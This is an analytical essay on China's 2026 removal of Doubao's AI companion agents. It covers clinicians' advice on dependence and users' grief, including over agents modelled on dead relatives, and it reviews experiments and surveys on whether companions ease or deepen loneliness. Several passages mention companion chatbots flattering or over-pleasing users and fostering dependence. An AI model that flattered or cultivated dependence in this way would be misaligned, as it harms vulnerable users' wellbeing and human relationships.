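Zhang Yuanyuan, who directs the counselling and treatment centre at Kangning Hospital in Ningbo, gave the most practical advice for adults. 字母榜's *那些赛博“失恋”的年轻人* (2026) quotes three recommendations. Users should treat AI as a tool and not as a soulmate. They should set a time limit, such as an hour a day, and gradually reduce their dependence. They should also keep seeing family and friends in person so that AI doesn't become their only confidant. The article appeared on 16 July, a day after Doubao's agents went offline, and is mostly about users who were losing their companions. Zhang's advice assumes that users still have access to a companion, which Doubao no longer offered.

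Sun recommends much the same for children who already depend heavily on AI, with limits on time first, then clubs and sport, so that real company gradually takes over. Tang Yicheng, who helps run a mental-health promotion centre in Beijing, told 孙厚铭 that treatment can't only take things away, because AI is the last thing some children have to hold on to. A mother in Fujian whose six-year-old had created dozens of chat characters limited his AI use and also required an hour of play with classmates after school and half a day outdoors on holidays. The boy was miserable at first, which reminded her of withdrawal, but his AI use later fell to less than an hour a day.

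Zheng suggests medication for patients with depression or anxiety, then cognitive behavioural therapy and, above all, family therapy. Some young patients improve in hospital but relapse soon after going home, which Zheng attributes to the unbroken vicious circle there. Zheng does not consider AI dependence a separate illness, and says most children have no serious physical withdrawal symptoms when they lose internet access. Some react as if to a break-up when the AI stops talking to them.

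The time limits differ. Zhang mentions one hour a day, Zheng becomes concerned above three, and the Measures require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Xiaoshui, a ChatGPT user in the 正面AI feature, spends an hour to an hour and a half every night on what she calls confession to a "cyber priest". That reaches or exceeds Zhang's limit but not Zheng's, and would not trigger the reminder. Zheng treats time only as a rough guide and looks for loss of control, chatting that takes priority over study, and damage to social life.

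Most of these people advised caution in use and took no position on policy:

| Speaker | Role | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Gaoyang | Psychotherapist, Anding | Caution; says blanket bans on children's use rarely work |
| Shi Daoming | Psychotherapist, Anding | Caution, and professional help when warning signs appear |
| Zheng Yi | Child psychiatrist, Anding | Early treatment; doubts that minor modes work |
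| Zhang Yuanyuan | Head of a hospital counselling centre, Ningbo | Caution and gradual reduction |
| Huang Xuebing | Head of a hospital clinical psychology centre, Beijing | Caution; calls teenagers' chats with AI unavoidable |
| Shen Jiahong, Xu Ke | Counselling supervisor; clinical psychologist | Caution |
| Chen Kehan | Therapist, Beijing | A ban on AI in psychological counselling |
| Li Yuting | Part-time therapist, Wuhan | Informed use; clearer rules on privacy and liability |
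| Liu Qi | Counsellor | No stated limit |
| Wang Zhechen | Researcher | No stated view on the Measures |
| Sun Hongyan | Researcher | The Measures, as timely but incompletely enforced |

No one in the table endorsed the shutdown, and the only one who clearly welcomed the Measures is a researcher. Chen proposed a ban in March, before the Measures were published, and it concerns therapy, not companionship. Still, several of the clinicians' worries match particular provisions. Huang's distinction between acceptance and agreement is close to the rule against excessive catering, and Xu's warning signs are the kind a provider would need to look for to warn of dependence. Such rules are hard to apply because, as 谢冰赋 (2026) points out in *今天，你跟AI聊了什么悄悄话*, a well-made product and an addictive one often look identical from outside.

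### Patients, state media and competition for clients

Clinicians rarely meet the people who chat with AI every evening and are fine. Zheng's own figures suggest how unusual a psychiatric hospital's patients are. About 70% of Anding's adolescent patients overuse the internet, whereas the 2023 figure for internet addiction that Zheng gave 赵子坤, presumably for young people in general, was 14.7%. In a survey of about 3,000 people aged 18 to 35 that 谢冰赋 cites, 71.7% regarded AI as a tool for efficiency and 16.5% as an intimate other to turn to for comfort. 李桂杰 and 宿希强 (2026) report in *青少年发展蓝皮书揭示未成年人用网新特征* on a national survey of minors with more than 49,000 questionnaires, in which 23.1% of those online worried about becoming psychologically dependent on AI, while 64.2% admitted to lacking self-control over short videos.

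These figures measure attitudes and worries, not cases of dependence, but they make it unlikely that Ranran is typical. Limits can be justified even if she isn't, because a rule can be worth having if it protects a vulnerable minority and burdens everyone else only slightly. A reminder or a ban on manipulative design places almost no burden on an ordinary user. Taking the companion away is a much greater burden, and the clinical evidence gives much less support for it.

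Much of this testimony also comes from outlets owned by the state, the Communist Party or its youth league. They had reason to print warnings while new rules were coming into force, and little reason to look for a therapist who thought the rules mistaken. Some of the warnings are very broad. Yue Weihua, president of Peking University Sixth Hospital, said in 央视网's *零拒绝陪伴 AI成了年轻人的情绪搭子* (2026) that over-reliance may harm attention, memory, executive function, social abilities, sleep and exercise. But the same press printed Xu's view that blanket bans rarely work and Sun's complaint about enforcement, which a campaign simply to promote the rules would have left out. Similar concerns also appear outside China. Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, reports that many American children who use AI daily say going without it would be hard. The lack of criticism of the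 shutdown is weaker evidence of therapists' views, because the state press might not have printed such criticism.

Therapists may also be protecting their livelihoods. Chen has lost a client over a chatbot's interpretation, and a private practitioner who wants AI out of counselling stands to benefit if it is kept out. Hospital staff have less of this motive, and therapists have even less where they are scarce. Sixth Tone reports that over a million people in China hold counselling certificates, but only a fraction of that number practise actively over the long term.

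Competition exposes a flaw in the comparison therapists tend to make between chatbots and good therapy. Chen may be right that a skilled therapist does what no chatbot can, but neither Xiaoshui nor Wei had found one. Xiaoshui tried human counselling after a two-hour commute home from work and was told that young people nowadays are all like that. A second attempt, for 800 yuan, went little better. Wei found a senior specialist condescending.

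## The case that sudden removal harms lonely users

Someone can accept everything the clinicians said about dependence, and even that AI companions do nobody any good in the long run, and still think the companies handled the removal badly. The argument is that users' attachment feels real to them, whatever the machine is, so losing a companion overnight causes grief. Friends and family often don't take that grief seriously, so the user mourns alone. The loss is hardest on people who had few others to confide in.

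### An attachment with no goodbye

Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, reports that she cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. ByteDance was directing users to its other companion app, but Li said it wasn't the same.

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes another 24-year-old, a postgraduate from Kunming identified only as Li. She came to spend more than five hours a day on Doubao talking to her companion, Scaramouche, a character from the video game Genshin Impact. She credits him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. On their last day, they went over shared memories of fireworks and cooking. She has since built similar agents on other platforms, but all have disappointed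 her. Li said she could understand the business and regulatory reasons for the decision, but not how bluntly the company carried it out.

Such grief doesn't depend on the chatbot having felt anything, since people also grieve for a house they grew up in. Cai Lianghua, who has long taught psychology in Chengdu, told 徐语杨 and 唐悟稀 (2026), in *付费“复活”AI恋人，“人机恋”的本质是孤独的镜像吗？*, that the feelings are genuine human emotions and that heartbreak is a normal reaction when the bond ends. Cai added that an AI lover activates the same dopamine reward system as a real romance. The article gives no evidence for that, but the argument depends only on Amy Sutton's more modest point to TechRadar that being heard by a machine can mean something to the person who is heard.

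A woman who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong was discussing dinner with her AI companion when she got an error message that the agent no longer existed, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). She had known the removal date, but she was working until nearly one in the morning and had never really thought about the parting. Zhan Wei, who had talked to an agent on the walk home from work for over a year, found out three days late. A relative had just died, and Zhan opened the app to talk about it once the family's affairs were settled.

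Before the shutdown, Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student in Shanxi, described to Bloomberg despair serious enough that anyone close to her should have helped her find support. The Star ran the report as *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken*. The crisis duties in Article 13 depend on the provider noticing such despair, normally from the chat. If a user has told only one agent about it, removing that agent also removes the provider's best chance of noticing.

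### Companions modelled on the dead

Luo Mengmeng lost her father in a car accident as a child, and in 2023 her grandfather died of lung cancer. She left her job and separated from her boyfriend. Last year she recreated her grandfather as an AI agent in Doubao from a description of his character and habits, and paid someone on the shopping site Taobao to clone his voice from old messages. The Paper's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) reports that she avoided the agent on its last day. After midnight she typed "Grandpa" and got a red exclamation mark, with a notice that she could no longer send it messages.

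Ma Lingyan, an assistant professor of journalism and communication at Minzu University of China, thinks users may experience the closure of an AI agent that recreates a dead relative as a second loss. In 何子尧 (2026), *把逝去亲人“留”在AI里的人*, a user surnamed Yang said something very similar about her recreated grandfather, that it felt as if a relative were leaving her again. Her grandfather had died two days before an important school exam, and she never got to see him one last time. Her grandmother died this May.

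Ma argues that young users who recreate a dead relative use the agent to deal with a farewell, apology or thanks they never managed to give, and that they don't usually mistake it for the dead person. Li Hui, another user in The Paper's article, refused her father's last request to meet, and he later died in a road accident. Ten years later, she told the agent recreating him that she was sorry, and that she had bought a flat, married and had a child. She said the agent's approval healed something, although she had given it only three facts about him.

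Ma calls this "bounded supportive companionship", in which users take comfort from the agent, know what it is and can leave when they choose. After the shutdown, users could no longer choose when to leave. A user surnamed Liu, whose boyfriend died in June, talked to his agent often at first, but had cut back on her own to talking only when she missed him badly. She called it a painkiller and knew that it couldn't replace him. The company cut her off within about six weeks of his death.

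It is less clear whether these agents help people grieve. Krueger and Osler, in *Communing with the dead online*, argue that for some people chatbots may help establish "continuing bonds", meaning an ongoing relationship with the dead person. In *和已故的人“再说一次话”*, 科技小蘑菇 (2026) describes an experiment by a team at the University of Colorado Boulder, in which 16 bereaved people talked to two AI versions of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One version spoke as the dead person and the other spoke about them. Nearly everyone preferred the first, and all 16 said they would use the technology again. But a facilitator was there to support them, and 40 minutes can't show the effects of a year of nightly conversations. The researchers don't know whether repeated reunions help people through grief or stop them accepting the death.

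The Paper takes the less favourable view, describing the agents as having postponed a farewell that eventually came anyway. If that's right, the shutdown may have ended something that was holding some users back, but its date had nothing to do with how any of them were coping. Not everyone who builds such an agent comes to rely on it. Xue Hanlin, an AI student at Peking University, built an agent of his father in just over three hours and then didn't talk to it for more than three months, according to *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解* (黄欣玥, 2026).

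### Grief that other people do not accept

Unrecognised grief, which psychologists call disenfranchised grief, is grief that others do not accept as legitimate. The American grief researcher Kenneth Doka introduced the term in the 1980s and set it out in a 1989 book. He used it for people who cannot openly acknowledge or mourn a loss and who get little support from others. For example, a secret lover may have no place at the funeral, and someone whose dog has died may be told that they can always get another.

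After a death that everyone recognises, relatives ring, employers give time off and people gather for a funeral. Someone whose grief is unrecognised gets much less of this help and may be ashamed of needing it. An AI companion's user is particularly vulnerable, because other people may deny both that there was a relationship and that anything was lost. Ma argues that bystanders to the shutdown may think the companion was only a program, which makes it harder for users to show their pain or look for help. Friends who were kind after a relative's death may see no reason to be kind again when an AI recreation of that relative is removed.

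Users' accounts fit this description. Several who spoke to 冷杉RECORD said they had stopped mentioning their AI relationships because people around them reacted with incomprehension or contempt. One woman's mother thought she was delusional. The restaurant owner had told nobody about her companion, and read their old chats at night until she fell asleep. Li Hui never considered telling her family about her father's agent, because they avoided talking about him.

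The protests against the shutdown also gave users a reason to hide their grief. To win support from outsiders, many campaigners insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their agents and were defending their digital intellectual property. This made tactical sense under rules that treat dependence as a harm, but it meant publicly denying the attachment behind their grief.

"Mourning alone" accurately describes many users' experience with family and friends, but it is less accurate about their lives online, where they found some recognition from each other. On 19 August, the Qixi festival, a Chinese equivalent of Valentine's Day, people mourned by posting their last conversations with AI lovers online. A user surnamed Tang, who had used agents mainly to develop stories about her own characters, joined an online protest on 1 August and felt that everyone was united.

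Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship and is not a therapist, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise this grief and that users can recover only once others acknowledge their distress. The second claim is too strong, since people sometimes get over losses that nobody around them noticed. The weaker claim that recognition makes recovery easier is plausible and would be enough for the argument. A company could also act on it at very little cost.

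### The users with the fewest alternatives

A user in Hebei surnamed Wang told Sixth Tone that she is not very sociable and has few friends at school. Her Doubao agent acted as her psychologist when she was overthinking late at night. She said her life has gradually become boring since the shutdown and that she misses the agent. Her account is less dramatic than Li Linlin's but closer to what people usually mean by loneliness.

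Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, was not especially attached to AI services. But she told Fu that when she moved to Chengdu for her first job, she knew nobody her own age, and AI gave her the experienced and tolerant listener she needed. She said that not everyone has enough support in real life. Removing the chatbot would not make people listen to a woman mentioned in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026), who said that only AI listened when she complained about her misfortunes and that other people called her melodramatic.

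In a Tencent Research Institute survey of 18- to 40-year-olds in China, 56% turned to AI with things that were difficult to talk about, while 14.4% preferred to confide in a person (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). These figures don't show how many people have nobody else to talk to. Some of the 56% may have close friends but find a chatbot less embarrassing. Reports also differ on another result from the survey. According to UTS, over 70% had formed an emotional connection with AI companions, whereas The Star describes a similar share as having experienced AI dependency at some point.

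Money and technical skill also affected how much people lost. Evangeline Qi, 24, worked with a technically skilled friend to extract her AI boyfriend's memories and prepare a copy on another platform. Xue published a free tool for exporting chats three days before the shutdown, and more than 200 people bookmarked the instructions. Users who could neither run such a tool nor pay someone to run it had to rely on what the company offered.

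But the most attached users are not necessarily the loneliest. Zhan was married, though unhappily at times. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that more and more people have romantic relationships with AI alongside human partners. Some of these users may have grieved more than Wang did and still had someone at home to talk to. The claim that the shutdown hurt isolated people most is reasonable, but it is based on a handful of accounts and the general idea that company helps people through a loss. Nobody quoted in these articles compared isolated users with others.

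### What researchers asked the platforms to do

Chen Yu accepts that agent shutdowns are inevitable for now. She prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans, and she asks companies to give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. She thinks users want to preserve "a relationship, a sense of being remembered" and the possibility of still being understood.

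Ma's position is similar, though perhaps more sympathetic to the companies. She says platforms have no duty to maintain an agent forever, and she credits most of them for announcing the closure in advance and leaving time to back up data. But she suggests a longer transition, a way to export chat records and important memories, and referrals to psychological help for users at high risk. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes companions with a built-in life cycle, so that users know from the beginning that the relationship will end.

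Doubao eventually offered part of this. When 何子尧 rang customer service on 20 July, five days after the shutdown, an employee said that users could now transfer their agents' data to Maoxiang with one click and that the settings would be preserved. They could not yet export the data to any other platform. This was an improvement on ticking messages one at a time, but many users had already spent their last days with a companion trying to save it.

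A character may also feel different after its data is moved. Tang tried Maoxiang but soon gave up, complaining of advertisements and characters that easily slipped out of their roles. A postgraduate whom 冷杉RECORD calls Xiaojing had talked for 673 days to an agent another user created and made public. Because it wasn't hers, she couldn't transfer any of the chats in early July, and the version she rebuilt by hand kept giving incoherent replies. In Chen Yu's terms, she had lost the sense of being remembered even though she had saved a character.

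A longer transition seems feasible, at least in theory. Doubao announced the closure 84 days after the regulator published the final Measures. ByteDance may not have decided until shortly before then, and uncertainty about the detailed standards partly excuses the delay. But the rules did not require the company to give users only twelve days' notice.

Few of the people making this argument are clinicians. Chen Yu and Ma are researchers, and 徐 and 唐 describe Cai as a psychology teacher without mentioning any work with patients. Zhang Yuanyuan, a clinician, gave advice in 字母榜's article about limiting use, but not about how a company should end it. These remarks are therefore weak evidence of what therapists think of the shutdown. The reasoning is still worth considering because much of it concerns notice, support and other people's reactions, which people can understand without a clinical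 licence.

### An agent that kept its user in the past

Both sides could cite the case of one user, whom Sixth Tone's article identifies only as Chen. The article states no connection between her and Chen Yu. Last November she built a Doubao agent based on a former boyfriend whom she wanted to talk to but couldn't. She entered his background and personality and uploaded recordings of his voice. Over the following months, she and the agent exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She thought of the two of them as living in a parallel universe, where she could finally say what she had bottled up.

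The chatting became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. As the agent grew more attentive than the real man had ever been, she began to value it above her memories of him. Her case is a very clear example of the substitution a clinician might worry about, and it would be hard to argue that she should have continued indefinitely.

But she stayed attached to him after the sudden shutdown. She grieved, joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another agent modelled on the same man on a different platform. Nothing she tried felt the same, and she would gladly pay if Doubao restored the feature.

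冷杉RECORD interviewed a woman it calls Yezi, who may be the same person, since she also had an agent based on a former boyfriend and about 35,000 messages. Yezi paid to export the chats and rebuilt him on another service within days. The new version had lost its sense of time and seemed to have no life of its own, but she was happy because he was still there. If she is the same woman, she gave the two reporters rather different impressions of how well the replacement worked, and readers of both articles could easily count her twice.

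### How much the distress proves

A user's grief over losing an AI companion shows attachment, but it doesn't show whether the companion was helping. People also grieve after leaving partners who treated them badly, and smokers miss cigarettes after they quit. Cai calls heartbreak over a lost AI lover normal, and also lists heartache and emptiness after an interrupted conversation among the warning signs of excessive dependence. Cai thinks that short and moderate use can ease loneliness for people who temporarily lack company, but shares the clinicians' worry that a companion will replace human relationships. Li Zhengxin fears that constant flattery will make people "more and more lonely".

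Reporters also look for people with striking stories, such as Yan, who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her AI boyfriend since May last year, or more than 600 a day. They are less likely to write about someone who made three characters, got bored and never noticed that they had gone. Complaint sites such as 消费保 had accumulated nearly a thousand complaints by mid-August, according to 冷杉RECORD. That is a small number compared with Doubao's hundreds of millions of users, but most people who are upset don't file a complaint, and those who are ashamed of the relationship have an extra reason not to. The interviews establish that some users suffered badly, but not how many did or for how long.

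Even among the people reporters found, some reacted more quietly. Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, told Bloomberg that she no longer wanted to invest her emotions in any AI tool and planned to take up hobbies in real life. Her reasons were that platforms can always change or face a crackdown, and that "the withdrawal process is just too painful". Supporters of the shutdown could count her decision as a success, though she learned to distrust the products by being hurt.

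The best reply to all these doubts is that sudden harm to people already dependent counts even if the dependence was bad for them. Doctors usually reduce long-term sedatives in steps, including for patients who should never have started them. The comparison has limits, since stopping some sedatives abruptly is physically dangerous and losing a chatbot generally isn't. But the reason for caution is the patient's current state, whether or not the drug was a good idea.

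People who stress the dangers of AI companions but welcomed the shutdown are in an awkward position. The more firmly they believe that users were dependent and had withdrawn from other people, the more harm they should expect from removing the companion at twelve days' notice. Someone who thinks the attachments were shallow can worry less about the removal, but also has less reason to want the companions gone.

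The reply justifies a slower ending with more help for users, but it doesn't give adults a right to keep a particular chatbot permanently. For minors with virtual partners, even a slower ending would have had to begin soon after the rules came out in April, because Article 14 prohibited those relationships from 15 July.

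## Whether AI companions reduce or deepen loneliness

Chatting with an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. Experiments published in 2026 provide little evidence that this relief builds up over time, and two studies that followed users for about a year found small signs that continued social use is associated with feeling worse. Critics and defenders of companions can both cite real findings because they are often discussing different time spans. Very little of this research covers people who had spent years with one character, who had the most to lose from the shutdown.

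### How researchers measure loneliness

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles introduced in the 1970s. The current version has 20 questions, such as how often a person feels left out or lacks companionship. Each answer scores from 1 ("never") to 4 ("always"), so totals range from 20 to 80, with higher totals meaning more loneliness. One pleasant evening barely changes the total, because the questions are about how often someone feels this way in general.

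Researchers can also measure state loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels right now, by asking before and after a chat. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of different types of companion users, cites earlier research in which companions eased state loneliness by making users feel heard. But someone may feel better after every nightly conversation and still give the same answers to the long questionnaire in March as in January.

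Many studies report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. On the UCLA scale, one standard deviation is roughly 10 points, so an effect of 0.1 is a change of about one point.

### Experiments with starting and stopping

In the newest of these experiments, people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the assistants' websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the 14-day group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

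The people who stopped for two weeks also met others in person more often. Some said they asked family members for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

About 84% of participants in this experiment said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AI can displace human contact even when people don't want it as a friend, but it didn't test an AI companion.

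Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from AI to help may report that it did. The one-day break for the comparison group was meant to reduce this problem. About a quarter of that group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the others. Perhaps most importantly, the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which left out anyone who valued a chatbot more than that.

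A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) came closer to testing an artificial friend. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team built to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another texted a fellow student they didn't know, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All the students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

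Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness scores fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Scores fell by about 2% among students who used the chatbot Sam, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab (2026). Over the two weeks, Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, although students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

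Sam failed despite expressing more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need to give support in order to feel that they matter, and students offered Sam much less empathy than they offered each other. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) gives a more practical explanation, that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

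The comparison slightly favoured the humans, because the paired students had briefly met in the laboratory before they started texting. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are. It didn't find that Sam made anyone lonelier, so it doesn't prove that companions deepen loneliness, though it is evidence that a kind chatbot may not help for long.

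Earlier experiments were more favourable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), later published in the Journal of Consumer Research, De Freitas, Uguralp and Puntoni found that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. They also found that companions relieved loneliness in a week-long study, and that people underestimated how much a companion would help them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, cites this work as evidence that companions relieve loneliness better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks.

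These results conflict less with the UBC trial than the titles suggest. Both teams found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot, but the UBC team also found that two weeks of these conversations didn't change how lonely the students felt in general. The teams disagree about whether talking to a chatbot helps as much as talking to a stranger. The meeting in the laboratory may explain part of this disagreement, and so may time, since a stranger can become a friend over two weeks of texting but has little chance to in a single session.

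In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages over four weeks.

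Everyone in that trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. More worryingly, participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of time at random, and people who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more.

### A year of use

Two or four weeks may be too short for substitution to occur, in which people give an AI companion time and trust they would otherwise give to other people. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They examined whether people turned to chatbots more after becoming lonelier, and whether they became lonelier after turning to chatbots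 more.

Researchers found evidence that when people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that after using chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated. This looks like the vicious circle that the Beijing clinicians described.

The evidence that chatbot use predicts greater loneliness is weaker than the evidence for the reverse. Chatbot use predicted greater loneliness when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. Feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use on the broader measure.

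Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at UBC and senior author on the trial with Sam, has an explanation for the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she describes social connection as part of a stable self-image that a technology wouldn't quickly reshape. That may be right, but the result from the single question may also have been partly chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

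An outside event could also explain the pattern. Someone whose close friend moves away might talk to a chatbot more and feel increasingly isolated in the following months, without the chatbot contributing to the isolation. The surveys asked about major life events, including relocations and break-ups, and Hedrih reports that these did not lead to more chatbot use. That makes the explanation less likely, though a questionnaire can easily miss a slowly fading friendship.

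The study also defined social use broadly. Asking a chatbot for advice on a life decision counted, and between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey. Most of these participants probably didn't have a companion in the sense that Doubao's users did.

Character.AI, an American app where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and personas they created, is much closer to what the Chinese companies removed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Half of the original group had already used the app for more than a year.

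People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily involved at the end had lower well-being. They also spent less time with people face to face, which statistically accounted for most of the link between involvement and well-being. Someone whose involvement was one standard deviation higher spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with others, and the association between time with others and well-being was similar in size. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

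Only one of the six questions in the well-being measure was about loneliness, so the result may reflect life satisfaction or mood as much as loneliness. Because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, they can't tell whether chatbots reduced that time or whether people who already had less company talked to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. The most intensive users were less likely to return, so the study could have missed heavy users who were seriously harmed or who were doing well.

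Two research groups produced all four of these 2026 studies. The experiment on giving up AI and the Character.AI study share four authors, including Diyi Yang of Stanford, and Dunn and Dunigan Folk worked on both of the others. The groups used different methods and broadly agree, which gives the findings some support, though less than agreement among four independent teams would.

### Why lonelier users don't prove harm

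Gallup's 16-country survey of young people, carried out with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and published in November, is much larger than any of these studies. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, while SecurityLab gives 15,925 and says the fieldwork ran from 28 May to 21 August.

The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship affects people's social lives, or something else explains the link. Another explanation could be the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which stood out among young people who had no friendships of any kind. Young people without such an adult might well be lonely and also more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The survey of Chinese pupils cannot distinguish between these explanations either.

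A one-off survey can mislead readers about how companions affect loneliness. Suppose that people who take up a companion initially average 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, where higher scores mean greater loneliness, while people who don't average 40. Three months later, the users average 47 and the non-users still average 40. The users have become less lonely, but a survey taken that day would find them 7 points lonelier than non-users. A newspaper could accurately report that companion users are lonelier, and many readers would wrongly conclude that the companions had caused the difference.

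Heavy use could reverse the gain. Suppose some users talk to their companion for three hours every evening and stop seeing their friends. They get the same 3 points of relief, but losing their friends' company adds 5 points to their loneliness score, so they finish at 52.

| Group (invented numbers) | Start | After three months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Light users | 50 | 47 | −3 |
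| Heavy users | 50 | 52 | +2 |

Researchers who surveyed people only at the end would find both kinds of user lonelier than non-users, but couldn't tell that one had improved and the other had got worse. Averaging over all users can also hide the harm. If four in five were light users, the average loneliness score would fall from 50 to 48. Researchers could then correctly report that companions reduced loneliness on average, even though a fifth of users had become lonelier.

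Measuring people twice isn't enough without a fair comparison. Many people start talking to a companion at a bad time, such as after a break-up, and would have felt somewhat better three months later anyway. If similar people without a companion had also gone from 50 to 48, only 1 point of the light users' 3-point drop could be credited to the companion. The UBC team used its journal writers as a comparison group for this reason. Because people were assigned to talk to Sam at random, the groups should have been similar at the start, and any change that would have happened anyway should have happened in all of them.

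Gallup's results also show why users' sense of relief can't settle the question. Six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. They rated it almost as helpful as others rated spending time with people in person. Yet it was young people with strong in-person friendships who felt lonely less often. People may be right that something helped them through an evening without being able to tell how it affected them over a year.

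AI companions can't explain the whole decline in people's contact with each other, because part of it happened before ChatGPT was released. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, analysed recordings from 22 studies and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 every year between 2005 and 2019. The Association for Psychological Science reports that this adds up to a 28% drop.

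### Who seems to benefit and who seems to be harmed

The best-supported benefit is short-term comfort. Someone who feels lonely at two in the morning, when friends are asleep, will probably feel better after talking to a chatbot. Nothing in these studies suggests that doing this now and then makes people lonelier, although none of them looked specifically at occasional users over many years.

People who use a chatbot to prepare for talking to someone may get a more lasting benefit. In another experiment that Dunn worked on, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others used AI for an unrelated task. Those who had prepared were more likely to go through with the conversation. The chatbot tended to be overly positive, but this did not lower their ratings of the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal.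 This supports Amy Sutton's hope that people can use a companion to practise, at least when they have a particular person in mind.

Evidence of harm most often concerns people who have little human support and rely on a companion for emotional help. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on an earlier study from Yang's laboratory, in which such users had lower well-being. *Self-Expansion Through AI* summarises other research similarly, describing heavy and emotionally dependent use as the main danger. However, the Stanford study measured people only once, so it cannot establish that companions worsen loneliness, as the headline suggests they may.

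The effect on the loneliest people is uncertain. They have the fewest alternatives, so a companion might help them more than it did students surrounded by possible friends, but they may also be the most likely to let it replace the few relationships they have. Dunn thinks chatbots could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, but says nobody yet knows whether they help the severely lonely. Dunn compares them to potato chips, saying "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them", though chips become a problem when they replace meals.

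On this view, harm depends on what a companion displaces. A widower who sees nobody on most days loses little human contact by talking to a chatbot after dinner, while a student who stays in her room to talk to one may lose a lot. The idea is sensible and fits the studies reasonably well, but none of these experiments tested it directly. None focused on older people either, though the Measures encourage providers to offer them companionship.

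### Applying the results to a custom agent of two years' standing

Li Linlin, who talked to her AI boyfriend for two years, differs from nearly everyone in these experiments. The students didn't choose Sam or give it a history, and they had known it for only two weeks. Many users of custom agents valued them mainly for remembering earlier conversations, but the review of attachment research notes that it is unclear whether Sam did.

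A character that remembers the user who built it might relieve loneliness better than Sam did. It could just as easily do more to keep that user away from other people, since a stronger attachment makes both more likely. Chen, a user whose agent copied a former boyfriend, described the second outcome, but one person's account can't show which is more common.

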